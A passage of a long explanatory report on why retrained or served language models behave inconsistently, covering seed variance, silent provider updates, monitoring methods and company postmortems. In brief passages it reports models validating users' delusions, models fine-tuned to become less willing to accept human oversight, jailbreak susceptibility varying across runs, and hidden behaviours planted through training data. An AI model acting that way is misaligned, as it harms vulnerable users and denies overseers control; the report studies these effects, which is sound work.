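barrier = max over α of [ L(αA + (1−α)B) − αL(A) − (1−α)L(B) ]

If the barrier is zero, there is no ridge between the two networks. But a large barrier could be misleading, because a network's neurons can swap places without changing what it computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. Finally, they compared the two networks' internal activity on the same inputs.

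In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a change to the starting weights only 0.01% as large as the weights themselves produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a change 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly made training less sensitive but did not remove the effect.

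The valley a run ends up in is plausibly determined very early. But no one has a theory as exact as the name "butterfly effect" suggests. In the simplest models of chaos, differences grow exponentially, but here neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew that way.

A developer can't make a model repeatable by controlling only the first 0.5% of its training. Summers and Dinneen switched on the noise only after 50 of 500 passes through the data and still got nearly the full variation in final accuracy. Their result also seems to conflict with that of Kwok and colleagues, who disturbed a network only once, while Summers and Dinneen kept the noise on to the end. The experiments measured different things too, and two networks in the same valley can still answer individual questions differently.

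The supplier has a better chance of reproducing the model if it keeps the pretrained checkpoint and repeats only the post-training, since Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the longest pretraining was the least stable, and the larger language model OLMo showed a similar trend on maths problems.

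The training recipe also affects how much a network's starting weights influence the result. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the starting weights in image classifiers. With a simple training method and small steps, average test accuracy varied by 26.5 points depending on the scale, even though every setting fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. With a well-tuned recipe, the scale made no difference to average accuracy, but the resulting networks may still make different mistakes.

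### Equal scores, different mistakes

Developers normally test a model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on this test. Which of these models a developer gets is a matter of chance, and they may behave differently on inputs that the held-out examples don't represent.

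With underspecification, two training runs on the same data may differ in whether they learn a shortcut. This is a different fault from a misleading pattern in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of the latter, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Every good model trained on those pictures would tend to use the ink, because it predicts the diagnosis there.

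Even on the standard test, equal scores leave plenty of room for disagreement. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they fail on the same ten questions, they agree on everything. If they share five errors, each has five of its own and they disagree on ten questions. If they share none, they disagree on 20:

disagreements = 2 × (10 − shared errors)

When a question has more than two possible answers, the models can also disagree by giving different wrong answers, but the maximum is still 20%. The CIFAR-10 networks were 90% accurate and disagreed 10.7% of the time, slightly more than half the maximum.

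D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet two copies disagreed on 16% of the pictures. Accuracy varied much more on altered pictures. On heavily pixelated ones, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict its accuracy there.

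They also used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies disagreed on 51% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26% and two copies that are both wrong can give different answers. But the copies' accuracies also varied more than random errors would explain, so some copies were systematically better than others.

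D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Among versions of a model that identifies skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied by more than chance easily explains, though the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

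The language example is closer to the shop's chatbot. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then used the models to compare sentences about a profession, such as doctor, with sentences about a man and about a woman. The difference between the two similarity ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. Someone who tested only one model could have concluded that this training data produces strong gender stereotypes or fairly weak ones, depending on the model.

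### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough public set of repeated runs for models that generate text. The set has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Five runs already existed, and the team added 45. All 50 used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and each seed set both the starting weights and how documents filled the batches. The team saved 154 checkpoints per run so that others could compare whole learning curves, not only the final models.

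Across training runs at a given model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose at about the same points in training and reached about the same level. So did the amount of grammatical information that could be read from the models' internal activity.

The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

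κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%. A kappa of 0.5 then means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The models are weak, and much of the disagreement probably comes from questions on which they do little better than guessing.

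In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss jumped during training and the scores fell suddenly. Statistics computed from the weights diverged from those of the other eight runs at that size long before the scores did. These statistics might therefore give an early warning, but van der Wal and colleagues could forecast final performance reliably from them only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time.

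Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same runs to compare the probabilities behind the answers. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions p and q that two models make for the next token:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ), where the sum runs over all tokens i

It is zero when the predictions are identical. One of the shop's two checkpoints gave "96", "120" and the third figure probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the other gave them 78%, 20% and 2%. For these predictions it is about 0.055, using natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text for pairs drawn from five seeds at each model size, and found four phases.

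- **Up to about step 16**, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
- **From step 16 to 256**, the models become much more alike. They are learning how common each word is, and that is the same in every run.
- **From step 256 to 2,000**, they move apart sharply as they start to use the preceding text, each in its own way.
- **After step 2,000**, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end about as far apart as they began.

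The loss fell throughout, so for a while the models became less alike even as they got better at predicting text. By the end, their predictions agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differed more than they had before training. Two chatbots trained from different seeds may therefore write in a similar style but differ on the words that carry the information.

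There is some evidence about average effects at a larger scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether it helps to train a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Its main comparison at 3 billion parameters used three seeds with the extra stage and three without. The effect on every category of task was in the same direction in all three pairs. A smaller effect, on repeating earlier text word for word, reversed in one pair.

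### When runs fall into two groups

An average over seeds is a good summary only if the runs cluster around it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found tasks where the runs don't cluster this way (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026). They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed between models of the same size, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

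This bears on a dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models get larger. Some researchers believe that models gain the ability once they reach a certain size, while others believe that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Zhao and colleagues propose that the probability of a training run succeeding changes steadily with size. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero, and that the chance of success rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The average score rises modestly, from 32% to 48%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 80%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may well see that jump.

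They also tested this on real language models. To avoid full pretraining, they gave the last layers of Qwen2.5 models new random weights 80 times and trained each version further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the right format. At 10%, the versions formed two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every version scored roughly in the higher group's range. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that range at 10%.

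The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. But the Qwen experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its setting suggests, because most of the split is about whether a damaged model relearns the format of an exam, and all the versions share the rest of their pretraining.

### A seed that outweighed the recipe

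Developers can easily mistake the effect of a seed for progress. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a current 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They compared training data and schedules for weeks before repeating one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. This 7.7-point range was wider than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

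The usual error bar, about 3.4 points either way for 1,000 questions, covers only the chance selection of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Rounding during inference can also change a score, though in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on 500 maths problems the standard deviation was only about one point.

To find a real difference of Δ points when seeds have a standard deviation of σ, a developer needs roughly this many runs of each version, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection:

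n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each version, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. Their estimate of σ is also very uncertain, since their three runs are compatible with a σ anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs were good and one was bad, which could also mean that this recipe occasionally fails rather than that its scores vary widely. One comparison, which found a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, did hold up because it used 15 separately trained models.

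Some other results varied little between the three seeds. Every run reasoned almost always in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer can't assume that a behaviour is stable just because it concerns style rather than correctness, and has to measure each behaviour over several seeds.

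### What recurs and what doesn't

These experiments suggest that averages over many inputs, and the curves they follow during training, are usually similar from run to run, while behaviour on a particular input often changes. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, two networks disagree on about 1,070, but the number they classify correctly typically differs by only about 30. The difference is small because the pictures that only one network gets right are split almost evenly between the two.

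Differences between training runs stop cancelling out when many answers depend on the same thing. In the Qwen exam experiment, a single formatting failure reduced a whole score to zero. In the Greek study, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model labelled them "unknown" instead. An average is therefore more reliable when it covers many unrelated inputs than when it measures a narrow skill or depends on a strict answer format.

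Safety behaviour can vary in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often pairs of 1-billion-parameter models refused each prompt. The refusal rates correlated at 0.98 when the two models shared a pretraining run and at 0.81 when their pretraining runs used different seeds. Repeating the pretraining run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.84.

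For the shop, this means that a retrained chatbot may have the same overall error rate as the old one but make its errors on different orders. It could stop giving the wrong refund on opened coats and start giving one on gift cards. The supplier would have to test the particular cases again, even if the average was good.

Nearly all of these pretraining experiments used small models. NVIDIA's 2026 model Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, more than 1,300 times as many as the largest PolyPythias model, according to *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to pretraining it. The guide's default set-up uses 768 GPUs. The main obstacle to repeating runs on that scale is the amount of computing required. Chang and colleagues report that another team pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, and that each run took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

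It isn't clear whether larger models vary more or less between training runs. In Fehlauer and colleagues' analysis, larger models became more similar to each other late in training, and in Zhao and colleagues' they relearned the exam format more reliably. But the only two outliers in PolyPythias were at its largest size, and bigger models also take on harder tasks, where success may again depend on the seed. The results from small models show that equal averages can hide different behaviour, but we can't tell from them how often that happens in a model of 550 billion parameters.

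### What exactly repeatable training would change

Fixing the seed takes little effort. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on the company's chips, distinguishes it from the stricter goal of getting bit-for-bit identical results. Fixed seeds were not enough to make the CIFAR-10 networks match, so a developer who wants to repeat a run exactly also needs deterministic kernels.

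According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of one widely used attention kernel can cut its speed by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method makes the slow part up to 1.28 times as fast. *DASH* also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit for bit to debug training at the Chinese company ByteDance. Software bugs and faulty chips can corrupt a run for weeks without being noticed, and comparing its loss with another run's gives little guidance because the loss is noisy.

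Most such systems repeat a run only on the same kind of machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters so that every step gives identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Besides fixing the order of addition, they had to remove several differences between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice, and some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Different makers' random number generators also turn the same seed into different draws, so the team computes each draw directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training text also doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work.

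The team published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digital fingerprint of each step's result. Anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and compare fingerprints, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run. This would expose a developer who had secretly added data, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. On the 48 GPUs used for the run, training was about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the model saw about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower on standard tests.

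An exact replay shows how a model came about, but it does not make training less sensitive to changes such as a different seed. Donaghy and colleagues say that their method does not remove biases from a model. With such a system, a supplier could recover January's checkpoint, including the refund error. Running the same recipe would reproduce the error every time, but a different seed could still produce a model without it.

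As with edits to a prompt, exact repetition doesn't show why a change worked. Suppose the supplier deletes an old refund policy from the training data, retrains with everything else identical, and the error disappears. Deleting an unrelated document, such as a cake recipe, might have had the same effect. To find out whether the policy's content mattered, the supplier would have to train several models with the policy and several without it, using different seeds, and compare how often the error appears.

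## Long-term monitoring of commercial models

Most companies that build on a language model don't have its weights. They send text and a model name to a provider's API (application programming interface) and get text back. If the shop's supplier rents its model this way, it can't keep January's checkpoint or be sure that the same name still refers to the same model.

### What a model name covers

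A model's answers depend on more than its weights. A provider can change other things that affect them without changing the model's name, including the system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text), the filters that block misuse, the sampling settings, the hardware and the serving software (Ristea and Mavroudis, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). A provider may also store the weights in a coarser number format to save money. Abraham and Bucknall (*Silent Updates*, 2026) call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. A new filter can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

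A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is supposed to refer to one fixed checkpoint, but a provider can move an alias, such as gpt-4o, to a new checkpoint. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a fixed version, but it does update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and says that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

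### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study shows how much an update can change a model, not whether a fixed version drifts.

In the first draft, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that this was not evidence of lost ability. It tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed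 "not prime". On a list of primes, that change in guessing lowers the score from close to 100% to close to zero, though neither version is doing any mathematics.

The revised study added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version therefore did better than the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. The disagreement may have arisen because the newsletter excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as 16,450, which is even. The March version may have identified the easy composites correctly and answered "prime" for the rest.

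Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction to reason step by step. The March version's responses averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged four. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference to the June version's. The newsletter distinguishes capability, which a model acquires in pretraining, from behaviour, which cheaper later training often changes. A model can keep a capability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt.

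The coding test shows the same problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%, which is nine more problems out of 50, so chance may account for some of the rise. The June version would have broken a product that ran the answers directly, but a product that stripped the marks first might have improved. The newsletter accepts that changed behaviour can do as much damage as lost ability to someone who relies on a model.

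Some answers change between runs even without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June versions disagreed on 27%, so most of that difference came from the update. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between versions, but without a repeat run of either version, it's hard to say how many of those changes the update caused.

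### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Asking thousands of questions every day is expensive, so outsiders rarely monitor commercial models continuously. In December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues published a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. These values can reveal a change to the model even when the text stays the same.

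The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The probabilities vary a little from request to request, partly because of server load, so the monitor repeats the request and averages the log probability of each token. It then compares the averages a(i) from two periods, over the n tokens that appeared:

S = (1/n) × Σ | a(i, before) − a(i, after) |

To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the monitor shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, something has probably changed.

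A prompt of one arbitrary letter is usually enough to detect a change in a model, because further training or a new number format typically alters weights throughout the network and so affects its output on unrelated prompts too. Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models and found that it could detect a single step of further training. Across all the alterations, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test of 100 algebra questions, a difference within the margin of error. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

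They then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by a particular provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

The rule for reporting a change was much stricter than the laboratory test. It compared 24 hourly readings with the next 24, and required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The checkpoint shipped by the shop's supplier raised the probability of "120" from 8% to 20% and lowered that of "96" from 90% to 78%. S for those two figures would have been only about 0.53, so the change would not have been reported. The count of 37 therefore probably leaves out many smaller changes.

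Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company hosting such a model chooses the number format and the software, so the model's behaviour can change even when the weights do not. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mostly serve closed models, had three changes between them, or about one per endpoint every four years. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had about one change per endpoint per year, but three changes are too few for a precise comparison.

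Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

A detected change may not matter to users. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers back into text. Moving a model to different chips could also shift its probabilities without noticeably affecting the quality of its answers.

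The method can also miss changes that matter. If a provider made a model's answers shorter at busy times, the first token could stay the same. A new filter that acts only on medical questions wouldn't affect the reply to "x" either. Most endpoints can't be monitored this way because they don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of working endpoints did. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

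### Many configurations under one dated name

OpenAI signals changes through the system fingerprint, a code it returns with each answer. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. They kept the prompt, seed and account the same and set the temperature to zero. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the alias gpt-4.1. For every name, the most common code accounted for less than a fifth of the answers.

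A dated name therefore doesn't correspond to one serving configuration. Different fingerprints don't prove that the answers changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint covers. A service that spreads requests over many groups of machines could return many fingerprints while using the same weights. The lack of large shifts at OpenAI in Chauvin and colleagues' data fits that explanation, although they collected the data in 2025. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

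### What providers disclose

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a comparison of what nine developers tell the public about the models they serve:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Document a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publish which version each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
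| Name the exact version they tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the tested version is the one served | 0 of 9 |

Only Anthropic names the version it tested, and only for some results, because others are the highest scores from several internal versions. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI gives results for "gpt-5-main" but doesn't say whether this is the same as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which API customers can request. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

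One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so another team might score borderline cases differently. The zero result is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the deployment has changed. Together AI was the only one of the seven to state the number format of each model.

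### ChatGPT-5 tested two months apart

A repeat test in 2025 found a much larger difference. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Graders recorded harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

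The API model gpt-5-chat-latest was tested in early October and compared with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which used the same 14 opening messages. An AI grader found that harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but that helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin in October. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but by only about 2.6 to one.

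The older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same on both dates, so a change in the simulated user or in the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI may have moved gpt-5-chat-latest to a new version, since its documentation says that this name points to the GPT-5 version that ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues' claim that the version remained the same is therefore too strong.

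Tests through the API may also not reflect how the consumer product behaves. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, even though OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the website's behaviour.

### How small a change a monitor can detect

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, complains that earlier studies of drift, including those by Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues, don't state the smallest change they could have detected. Kaplan proposes calibrating the test by comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and by testing models altered by known amounts to measure its sensitivity. When the test finds no change, the report should say how large a change it could have missed.

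For a behaviour that occurs at a rate p, a monitor that takes n independent samples before and after a possible change can reliably detect a difference of roughly:

Δ = 3.24 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

If the chatbot gives the wrong refund in 8% of chats, we can detect a change of about four percentage points with 1,000 test chats on each date. Detecting a one-point change takes about 15,000 on each date. These figures assume the same risk of a false alarm and the same chance of detection as the earlier formula for seeds.

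Kaplan tested the approach by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With 180 questions per trait, the test could detect shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits didn't change, even though the models had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight.

The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, one model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of its training advice grew, but with reasoning on, they showed almost no effect until that share reached 90%. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiment used deliberate changes to small models, so it doesn't show how often providers' updates have such effects.

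People who monitor some commercial models now have less control over the models' settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Customers using that version can't request greedy decoding, so they have to estimate how often a behaviour occurs from many samples.

Monitoring can show that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed or why. A new checkpoint, a lower-precision number format and an edited system prompt can all change the same probabilities. If the model's weights are published, an engineer can run them in several formats and see which best matches the host's output. Otherwise, the engineer has to rely on what the provider says.

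### When a provider withdraws a model

Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders usually can't rerun published tests on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 17 February 2026 as the date for removing chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, about two months before Kirgis and colleagues published their results on it.

A provider can also withdraw a model during a study. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. While the test was being designed, Google changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice and deprecated the earlier ones. The newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often on topics such as committing physical violence, so results from the earlier versions no longer described the model that people could use.

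OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will follow on 14 January 2027, including three of the four dated versions that Ristea and Mavroudis monitored. OpenAI announced the January shutdown only three months ahead, which appears to fall short of its minimum. Complaints about the notice appeared in a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

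Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Other companies that host Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock, for example, scheduled its retirement of Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's. A later date can give researchers more time, though the host may run the model with different software or filters.

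In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*). It hopes to make past models available again, but it didn't promise public access because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no comparable promise about weights.

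Repeating a test exactly would require the old system prompt, filters and serving software as well as the old weights. Researchers can preserve part of this evidence by saving what they sent and received. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, which helped the newsletter check their conclusions within weeks. Once a model is gone, others can still regrade its saved responses, but they can't find out how it would have answered a new question.

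## Companies' own accounts of what went wrong

Providers sometimes explain a change in detail. Their engineers have the weights, the serving code and the logs, so they can collect evidence that no outside monitor could. The shop's engineer would ask of any such account whether the company reproduced the behaviour, how it found the cause, whether removing the cause removed the behaviour, and whether the explanation predicted anything else.

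### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the complaints to three faults in the systems that serve the models.

One fault Anthropic described was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an answer in English could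 contain a Thai word. Engineers corrected the routing and reversed the setting. Anthropic gives the dates of these fixes but no measurements of answer quality before and after them.

The remaining fault affected how the servers selected tokens. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to a mismatch in number formats. Some steps ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the mismatch on demand, rewrote the selection code, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

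Removing the workaround exposed another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes it sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The engineers' explanation had identified a real cause, which they could reproduce, but it was incomplete and wrongly implied that the workaround was no longer needed.

The deeper bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, its evidence was user complaints consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate method with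 an exact one, which should prevent the error whatever triggers it.

### Complaints that internal tests missed

In spring 2026, customers complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The company eventually found three causes, none of them in the model's weights.

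On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Based on internal tests, the company expected slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. It failed to predict that customers would dislike this trade-off, and it restored the old default on 7 April. Customers could check this cause themselves at any time by setting the effort back to high.

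A second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the model's input, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a customer returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. As the model lost more of this record, it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

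Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Deleting the reasoning also changed the text, so the servers couldn't reuse work they had stored. Anthropic believes this led to a separate complaint, that customers were reaching their usage limits too quickly, but it reports no test of this.

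The company also checked whether an automated reviewer could have caught the bug. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code, and the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

The last cause was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, which limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

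This is an intervention, since only the prompt changed and the weights stayed the same. But Anthropic doesn't say how many lines and evaluations it tried, or how much the score varies by chance. If engineers make 20 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one. The similar drop in two models makes a chance result less likely. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless alone. A 3% drop on one evaluation doesn't show how many of the complaints the instruction caused.

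### A search that missed a fault

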